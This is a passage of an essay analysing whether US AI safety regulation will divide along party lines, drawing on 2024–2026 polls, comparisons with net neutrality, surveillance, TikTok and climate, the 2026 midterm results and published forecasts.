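Few voters in either party want to stop states from regulating AI. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, only 16% of all voters and 20% of Republicans supported doing so. Half of voters would let states act until Congress passes federal rules, and 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely.

The institute adds the last two groups together and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. But the half who chose the middle option may well accept preemption once a federal law exists. Their answer suggests that they oppose the moratorium the Senate rejected in 2025, which offered nothing to replace the state laws, but not that they would oppose a bargain in which a strong federal law overrides weaker state ones.

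### When the price is the lead over China

Republican politicians who oppose strict rules usually argue that such rules would benefit China, and this is the argument for developing AI quickly that Republican voters are most receptive to. In a June survey of 3,488 adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in AI. The gap between age groups was larger, with 56% of people aged 65 and over saying this compared with 26% of those under 30.

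People can want both leadership and safety, so the more telling polls ask them to choose.

| Poll | The choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | Careful, controlled approach or a race to build the most powerful systems | 75% of each party chose the careful approach |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% chose careful development, with Democrats keener |
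| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules even if China might take the lead | A majority in favour, and more Republicans for than against |
| Politico, September 2026 | Slowing down to reduce the danger, and perhaps falling behind | Split |

The first result comes from Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI* and the second from Balara (2025). Both questions made caution sound as if it had few drawbacks. Respondents could choose careful development while believing that the United States would stay ahead anyway, and "careful" is an attractive word to use in only one of the options.

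The polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping up with China. Most preferred stricter rules, Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. In the company's poll a year earlier, majorities of both parties wanted rules even if they might make American companies less competitive globally. For 2026, Swartz says only that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, not whether they were a majority. Republican support may have slipped, or naming China may have made the choice harder.

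Politico's question went beyond tighter rules to slowing AI down. According to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries to reduce the risk. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead.

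The four polls suggest that support for caution falls as its drawbacks become clearer, and falls further among Republicans. But the polls differ in their samples, dates and wording, as well as in how they mention China. To isolate the effect of framing AI as a race with China, a pollster would have to give two random halves of one sample the same proposal and mention China to only one half.

In Pew's June survey, only 12% of Americans said the United States was ahead of China in developing AI, while 36% said China was ahead and a third were not sure. Republicans were more optimistic, but they were also more likely to name China, by 30% to 17%. Many people who are asked about losing America's lead must therefore put a value on something they do not believe the country has. A warning about falling behind could give them a reason to want to catch up, or it could seem irrelevant to them.

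### Whether voters know where their leaders stand

Trump has resisted slowing AI development, citing competition with China. If Republican voters had followed him, they would probably support safety rules much less than they do. One explanation is that many have not noticed his position.

*Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, asked whether Trump gives more priority to innovation or to safety. Among Republicans, 42% said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% were not sure. Since 73% of Republicans put safety first, many of them must think that he agrees or be unsure of his view. But the 73% and the 42% overlap by at least 15 points, so at least 15% of Republicans put safety first while believing that Trump puts innovation first.

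Republicans' loyalty to Trump has only partly carried over to AI. In the same survey, 77% of Republicans approved of his job performance, but only 40% approved of his AI policy, while 18% disapproved and 42% had no view. Democrats were more decided, with 86% disapproving of his AI policy. This fits the idea that people can react against the other party's leader before they have learned much about their own party's position, although many Democrats may simply disapprove of everything he does.

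Neither party has yet persuaded the public that it would handle AI better. In the September AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans trusted their own party more. When pollsters push people to choose, more of them pick a party. In an April poll (Fox News 2026), voters favoured the Democrats by 51% to 46%, and 84% of Republicans picked their own party. Most of those answers probably reflect general party loyalty rather than a view about AI.

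None of this shows how Republicans would answer if they all knew Trump's position. An experiment like Barber and Pope's could, but the result would depend on which position the researchers described. Trump has opposed slowing AI down but has also signed the White House accord.

### Data centres

Voters are more likely to encounter data centres near home than any other part of the AI industry, and Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres played a prominent role in major races before the November 2026 elections. But opposition to a local data centre is weak evidence of how people would vote on a law requiring companies to test their models, because a data centre can raise electricity bills, use a lot of water and spoil a view whether or not its models are dangerous. The environment is one of the few aspects of AI policy on which the parties clearly differ, since Democrats in the AP-NORC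 poll gave more weight to limiting environmental harm and Republicans to economic growth. A Republican who welcomes a data centre for its tax revenue may still want the government to review the most advanced models, and a Democrat who fights one over its water use may never have considered the question.

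## Whether the earlier cases predict how AI safety will divide

The earlier disputes suggest three different predictions about how the parties will divide over AI safety rules. If AI follows net neutrality, Democrats will support strict rules for companies and Republicans will oppose them. If it follows surveillance, each party will want limits mainly while the other holds the White House. If it follows children's online safety, most politicians in both parties will agree that companies need rules but struggle to pass a law. Which prediction is most plausible depends on which features of the earlier cases shaped the parties' positions.

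### Seven disputes compared

A positive gap in this table means Democrats were more willing than Republicans to restrict the body in the second column. The voter figures come from polls that asked quite different questions, so only large differences between rows are informative.

| Issue | Who is bound | Older party quarrel | Did a president take a side? | Proposed tool | Public attention | Gap among politicians | Gap among voters |
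|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net neutrality | Internet providers | Utility regulation | Obama for | Strong: common-carrier rules | Low, with bursts | 94 (Senate, 2018) | 8 (2022) |
| Internet privacy | Internet providers | Utility regulation | Trump against, quietly | Moderate: opt-in consent | Low | 100 (Senate, 2017) | 0 (2017) |
| Surveillance | Government | Security or civil liberties | Sitting presidents wanted renewal | Strong: warrants | Uneven | −20 (House, 2024); 88 (House, June 2026) | 27 (2026) |
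| Content moderation | Social media companies | Free speech or protection from harm | Trump and Biden both attacked Section 230, for opposite reasons | Strong: lawsuits and fines | High | Opposite aims, no single vote | 31 (2023) |
| TikTok | One company | Little | Trump for a ban, then against | Very strong: ban or forced sale | High | −17 (House, 2024) | −9 (2025) |
| Children's safety | Online platforms | Little | No clear clash | Strong: duty of care | High | 2 to 3 (Senate, 2024) | Small |
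| AI safety | Developers of the most capable models | Regulation of business; rivalry with China | Biden for, Trump mostly against | From disclosure to blocking a model | High and rising | 2 (Senate, 2025, on state laws) | −5 to 24 (2026) |

The strictness of a measure is a poor predictor of how the parties will split on it. Forcing the sale of TikTok was the harshest measure in the table, and House Republicans supported it more than House Democrats did. A president's involvement does not explain much either, since Trump said almost nothing in public about internet privacy and the Senate still split completely along party lines.

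Of the possible explanations, the older dispute that an issue revives fits the earlier cases best. Politicians divided almost entirely by party over rules for internet providers, which revived an argument about utilities, and much less over TikTok and protecting children online. But this explanation is also the easiest to apply in hindsight. In 2006 the Christian Coalition saw net neutrality as a free speech issue, and an observer could have seen it as a dispute between two industries. AI safety is also hard to classify in advance, because a law on testing models can look like business regulation or like protection against biological weapons.

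### What each pattern predicts

If AI safety follows the utility-regulation pattern, Democrats will support strict AI rules and Republicans will oppose them. Republican leaders in Washington have mostly fit that pattern. In September Trump called warnings of existential risk a "HOAX", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the companies were responsible for safety, according to Newsroom America's *NPR Reports AI Safety Debate Becomes Political Flashpoint Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (2026).

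Evidence from state and local government is mixed. Brookings' *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* finds that the states introducing the most AI bills tend to lean Democratic or have Democratic governors. But those counts include bills that promote AI, and Heonuk Ha's *Making AI policy* (Niskanen Center, 2025) reports that Democrats in Congress have been both more active on AI and more positive about promoting it. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that Republican officials supported regulation less than Democratic ones in 2022 and 2023, but that the gap seemed to be shrinking and most Republicans had come to support regulation. The clearest exception to a partisan pattern is the Senate's 99–1 vote to protect state AI laws.

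If AI follows the surveillance pattern, positions will shift with control of the White House. Voters' confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI has shifted this way, but support for AI rules has so far been steadier. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to want the government to review models before release, even though Trump's officials would now do the reviewing. That could change if a bill gave one official the power to block a model, since the choice of Bill Pulte was enough to turn some committed Democrats against renewing Section 702.

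If Republicans react against Democratic leaders, as Merkley and Stecula concluded they did on climate change, a prominent Democratic campaign should reduce Republican support for AI rules. Biden's executive order had roughly this effect on Republican politicians, though most Republican voters still want regulation. Basu (2026) reports in *Washington's AI paralysis* that Barack Obama has been privately urging Democrats to make AI a top priority. A public campaign by Obama would be a better test. It would resemble his intervention on net neutrality in 2014, after which Republican opposition to fast lanes fell.

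Jacobson and colleagues expect conflict to grow as proposals move from disclosure to stronger tools. But Republicans attacked Biden's fairly light order, and by September 2026 two of their leaders, John Thune and Ted Cruz, were discussing a federal power to block models. Nobody knows how many of their colleagues would vote for that. The strictest proposal, from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence and pause advanced development, with up to 20 years in prison for violators. Basu describes Democrats as split over whether to go that far, so a vote on it might divide Democrats from each other more than from Republicans.

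The political scientist Kyle Saunders, in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, points out that forecasts also depend on whether party leaders shape voters' views or voters mostly pick the party that matches their existing outlook. In the first case, AI will divide voters however party leaders choose. In the second, it will divide them according to their views on technology, jobs and regulation, whoever runs policy. Saunders favours the second account, which he has defended since the 1990s, while Lenz's panel studies support the first for unfamiliar policies. If Trump signed a strict safety law, Republican voters would become more favourable to such laws under the first account but would hardly change under the second.

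### The climate analogy

People who expect AI safety to become partisan usually cite climate change. In the late 1990s about half of each party told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats and four in ten Republicans said so. Some Republican politicians had supported the main remedy, tradable pollution permits. The first President Bush signed a law in 1990 that let power companies trade permits for the pollution that causes acid rain, and John McCain proposed a similar scheme for carbon when he ran for president in 2008. In 2009 the House passed a carbon trading bill with the votes of 211 Democrats and eight Republicans, a party gap of 78 points.

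*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on an online forum, applies this history to AI. It argues that climate campaigners had about as universal a message as possible, but their cause still came to be seen as left-wing. Carbon taxes and limits on drilling threatened rich industries, which spent decades presenting the cause that way. The remedies also resembled things the left already wanted, such as regulation and international agreements. Activists made matters worse by campaigning on many other subjects, so sceptical Republicans saw climate policy as part of a package they disliked. The essay warns that AI safety has similar weaknesses, because "regulate tech companies" sounds left-wing and "beat China" sounds right-wing.

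The essay offers no evidence that activists' other causes made a difference. Its point about remedies also needs qualifying. Protecting the ozone layer required regulation and a treaty, yet the Senate approved the treaty 83–0 in 1988. Ronald Reagan supported it, and the largest manufacturer of ozone-depleting chemicals expected to sell substitutes. Left-wing remedies therefore seem to divide the parties only when someone powerful has a reason to fight them.

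Several companies that AI safety rules would bind are asking for rules, which oil companies seldom did when Congress was debating carbon limits. Unlike a fuel tax, testing a few advanced models would have no noticeable cost for most households. A long pause in AI development would have a more noticeable cost, since much of the stock market now depends on AI.

One reader replied to the essay that the division over climate is less natural than Americans assume. Nearly half of prospective Reform UK voters, whose party is well to the right of the Conservatives, support climate action. The reader suggested that AI might instead divide nationalists from internationalists. American polls give this some support, because Republicans become less cautious about AI when the question mentions falling behind other countries.

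Covid-19 is a more worrying comparison because it suggests that a common danger may not hold the parties together. The virus could kill anyone, and the government was asking people to protect themselves as well as others. Yet in July 2020 Pew Research Center found that 85% of Democrats but only 46% of Republicans considered it a major threat to public health.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans in November 2026 (Franzen, 2026). Partisan sorting in Congress usually happens through this kind of replacement. Some of the defeated Republicans were unusually open to AI rules. Susan Collins of Maine, who co-sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium on state AI laws, lost her seat. Mike Rogers, who had said that "we must slow down development" of AI, lost in Michigan.

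Campaign spending had similarly lopsided results. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists nine candidates backed by Public First, the network that Anthropic helps to fund. All four Democrats won, including Scott Wiener, the author of California's AI safety bills, who will join the House. Four of the five Republicans lost. The network had tried to build support in both parties, but most of its winning candidates were Democrats. Most of these results are weak evidence of voters' views on AI, since Democrats were winning almost everywhere.

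Other groups want voters to associate the issue with Democrats. In January 2026, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*, 11 organisations urged Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, to offer a policy that "breaks with Trump's deregulatory vision". During the campaign, Tomorrow Together, a committee run partly by a former aide to Kamala Harris, opposed six Republicans, and all six lost. According to Gage, the committee and an allied group want to make the industry's money toxic and make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry. Democrats may conclude that attacking AI companies wins elections, even if it made no difference in these six races.

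### Divided factions and divided companies

The opposing case starts from AI's poor fit with the existing divide between the parties. Saunders sorts politicians, officials and donors into four groups, with supporters and critics of AI in each party. Critics such as the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren attack the same companies in similar terms but want different remedies. Democrats who favour AI see it as a source of jobs and a way to compete with China, according to Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* (2025). A pro-AI group even spent about $1 million supporting Rogers, weeks after he called for development to slow down.

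However, factions within the parties are weaker protection against partisan sorting than they appear. Democrats were also divided on net neutrality in 2006 but united by 2018. Disagreement among companies did not keep the issue bipartisan either. Google and Amazon opposed Comcast and AT&T for years while the parties moved apart.

AI companies are also divided over regulation, but Anthropic is asking Congress to regulate Anthropic itself, whereas Google supported net neutrality rules that would bind other companies. Republicans who dislike imposing rules on unwilling businesses therefore have less to object to, although David Sacks's complaint about "regulatory capture" shows that they can still object when a company asks to be regulated.

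Voters of both parties also recognise many of the same dangers. In a poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with national security, four in five Americans said the government should put safety and data security first even if that slowed AI down. *Both parties agree on AI*, the consultancy Penta's compilation of polls, finds party gaps of 11 to 14 points on subjects ranging from where to build data centres to fear of losing one's job. These gaps are smaller than the voter gaps on surveillance or online misinformation.

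Some members of Congress are trying to keep AI safety bipartisan. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that George Whitesides and Don Beyer, both Democrats, are starting a House group on AI safety with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Whitesides rejects the choice between doing nothing and banning AI. Joining a caucus commits a member to very little, so the number of Republicans who co-sponsor its bills will be more useful evidence of bipartisan support.

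The evidence suggests that AI in general is more likely to become partisan than safety rules for the most capable models are. Democrats can campaign on data centres, jobs and the industry's closeness to Trump. Voters may then treat a testing law as part of the same fight, but Republican leaders have already cited the threat from weapons, which gives them a separate reason to support one.

### Forecasts and how they have fared

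In October 2024 the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for safety rules, declared in *The Need for AI Safety Has Bipartisan Consensus at the Highest Ranks* that support for AI safety would hold however the election went. Its evidence was thin, consisting of a speech by Biden and a social media post by Ivanka Trump, who held no office. The group also called Gavin Newsom the "lone dissenter" on California's AI safety bill, though Nancy Pelosi and eight other Democrats in Congress had opposed it. The claim of lasting support has held up better for the Senate than for the White House, where Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI less than four months after the paper appeared.

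In an April 2025 interview with Pethokoukis (2025), *The political economy of AI*, Anton Leicht predicted that if AI caused visible harm, Democrats would blame the administration's light-touch regulation and its ties to the industry, and that very restrictive policy would follow if that message won votes. Democrats have since adopted much of the message, but Congress has not yet passed such a policy.

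In October 2025, Sanders and Schneier's *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* described Republicans as naturally inclined to doubt any regulation and Democrats to resist corporate power, but expected events and opportunism to decide what happened next. In December, the Institute for Family Studies' *The Coming War Over AI Will Define The 2026 Midterms* (2025) forecast that AI would split both parties' coalitions as well as the industry. The split happened, but the title's claim that AI would define the midterms was too strong. According to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but prices, the war with Iran and corruption also hurt Republicans.

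In December 2025, users of Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, gave a 72% chance that AI policy would be explicitly partisan before 2030. In March 2026 they gave it a 70% chance, and a 50% chance that AI would be a highly partisan issue in the 2028 presidential campaign. These odds depend heavily on what the people settling the bets count as partisan. An issue can also be important without dividing the parties. Chris McGuire predicts in *The Coming AI Backlash* that AI policy will be the most important issue of the 2028 election, which could happen even if both candidates promised strict rules.

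Forecasters disagree most clearly about the next Congress. In September Basu considered consensus on federal regulation almost unimaginable, probably until early 2029, whoever won the midterms. The day after the election Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, predicted that in the first few months of 2027 Congress would pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with compulsory testing and government approval for the most powerful models.

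Hashim expected Democrats to have as many as 56 senators and 261 House members, so they would need only four Republicans to end a filibuster. He thought such a large defeat would embolden Republicans to defy Trump and might persuade Trump to sign the bill. If Trump vetoed it instead, and every member voted, overriding the veto would take at least 11 Republican senators and 29 House Republicans. Hashim's forecast therefore depends heavily on Trump changing his mind, which he has done before on TikTok and surveillance.

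### Advice for keeping AI safety bipartisan

Kashner and Stalinski's experiment suggests that it helps to explain a policy to people before they learn where their party stands. It is late to do this for AI, but perhaps not too late, because 42% of Republicans had no opinion of Trump's AI policy in September. The benefit would probably be small, since hearing the arguments first changed Republicans' donations by only a few cents, and campaigners could not repeat the exercise with millions of voters.

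There is stronger support for recruiting messengers from both parties. If Republicans react against Democratic leaders, they should react less when Republicans make the same case, and Levendusky found that cues had almost no effect when the parties looked divided. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* applies this to campaigning, recommending that safety organisations take no position on other subjects, that their public figures keep unrelated opinions to themselves, and that they cultivate allies on both sides. The midterms showed a practical problem with cultivating allies, who can lose their seats.

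*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) proposes that Republicans will accept limits on AI output more readily when the stated reason is safety than when it is reducing bias. This is an expectation rather than a finding, but it matches events in Idaho, where a bill on court software passed unanimously after its sponsor stopped talking about bias. Yet the safety framing may not stay neutral. Trump's officials removed "safety" from the name of the government's AI institute, so the word had evidently become partisan to them.

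Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that technical questions should stay out of public view, because once an AI issue becomes prominent, policy depends on the national mood and on whichever grievance politicians can attach to it. Prominence can help block a policy. The coalition that defeated the moratorium on state laws ranged from Nashville musicians to people who fear human extinction, and its members only had to agree to oppose it. Writing a law requires agreement on details, which they never had. Leicht admits that delaying the public's say raises a democratic objection, but he replies that elected representatives deserve a chance to work out a solution before voters judge it. After the autumn's resignations, warnings and campaign advertising, it is probably too late to keep the most capable models out of the news.

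### The case for letting one party own it

All this advice assumes that bipartisan support is worth the concessions and delay it may require. The state privacy laws suggest the concessions can be large, since these laws won support from both parties mostly by relying on opt-out consent and denying people the right to sue. An AI law that every faction accepted might likewise require companies to do little more than publish safety plans. Waiting for agreement can also leave an industry without rules for years. Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer, as summarised by Newsroom America, notes that Congress debated social media for years after 2016 without passing meaningful rules, which left judges and juries to regulate the platforms.

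garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, argues that campaigners worry too much about partisan allies. When a cause is popular and prominent, a politician who adopts it gains support and the cause does not suffer. As evidence, the post cites Trump's retreats on tariffs and on the federal operation in Minneapolis, both under fierce partisan attack. It also mentions conservatives who agreed with Sanders about surveillance cameras while insisting that they disliked him. Pressure of this kind, on the post's account, is the most likely way to move Trump on AI.

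The earlier cases partly support this argument. Most Republicans opposed the repeal of internet privacy rules in 2017, but their party repealed them anyway and suffered little political damage. However, few people were following the issue, and Garrison's claim is limited to prominent issues. The piracy bill of 2012 fits the claim better, because its sponsors dropped it within days after millions of people objected. Climate change fits it badly, since decades of publicity and Democratic support left Republicans more sceptical than before.

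Laws that one party passes alone also have a mixed record of survival. The Affordable Care Act passed in 2010 without a single Republican vote and survived the Republicans' attempt to repeal it in 2017. The climate law of 2022 passed the same way, but three years later Republicans cut many of its clean-energy tax credits. Agency rules fare worse, as the FCC's reversals on net neutrality showed. An audit requirement for AI models would probably be easier to repeal than a health law that benefits millions of people, because few voters would notice the loss.

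Democrats cannot yet pass an AI safety law alone. They had 60 senators when they passed the health law, and they passed the climate law through a budget procedure that avoids the filibuster. They will have fewer than 60 in January, and a law on testing models would have difficulty qualifying as a budget measure. Trump also keeps his veto, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Owning the issue might still help Democrats by making Republicans afraid to vote no, as garrison expects.

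### What seven cases cannot settle

Seven disputes are far too few to separate causes that overlap this much. They are also not independent, because the same parties, and often the same people, fought them. Trump appears in every row of the table except perhaps children's safety, and Ed Markey and Ted Cruz appear in several. If a different Republican had won the presidency in 2016, half of the table might look different.

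The choice of cases is a larger problem. Net neutrality and surveillance attract researchers and journalists partly because politicians fought over them, while technology rules that caused no fight are easy to forget. The Senate passed a law against junk email by 97–0 in 2003 and a bill against automated phone calls by 97–1 in 2019. Including every such law would make partisan division look much less common, but it would also add many subjects that matter less to powerful companies than AI does.

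None of the earlier disputes involved a danger comparable to the one that safety advocates describe. Politicians had years to settle into their positions on slow video and targeted advertising. A serious AI accident could change opinion within days, and the direction of that change might depend on who was president, which company was responsible and which politician spoke first.
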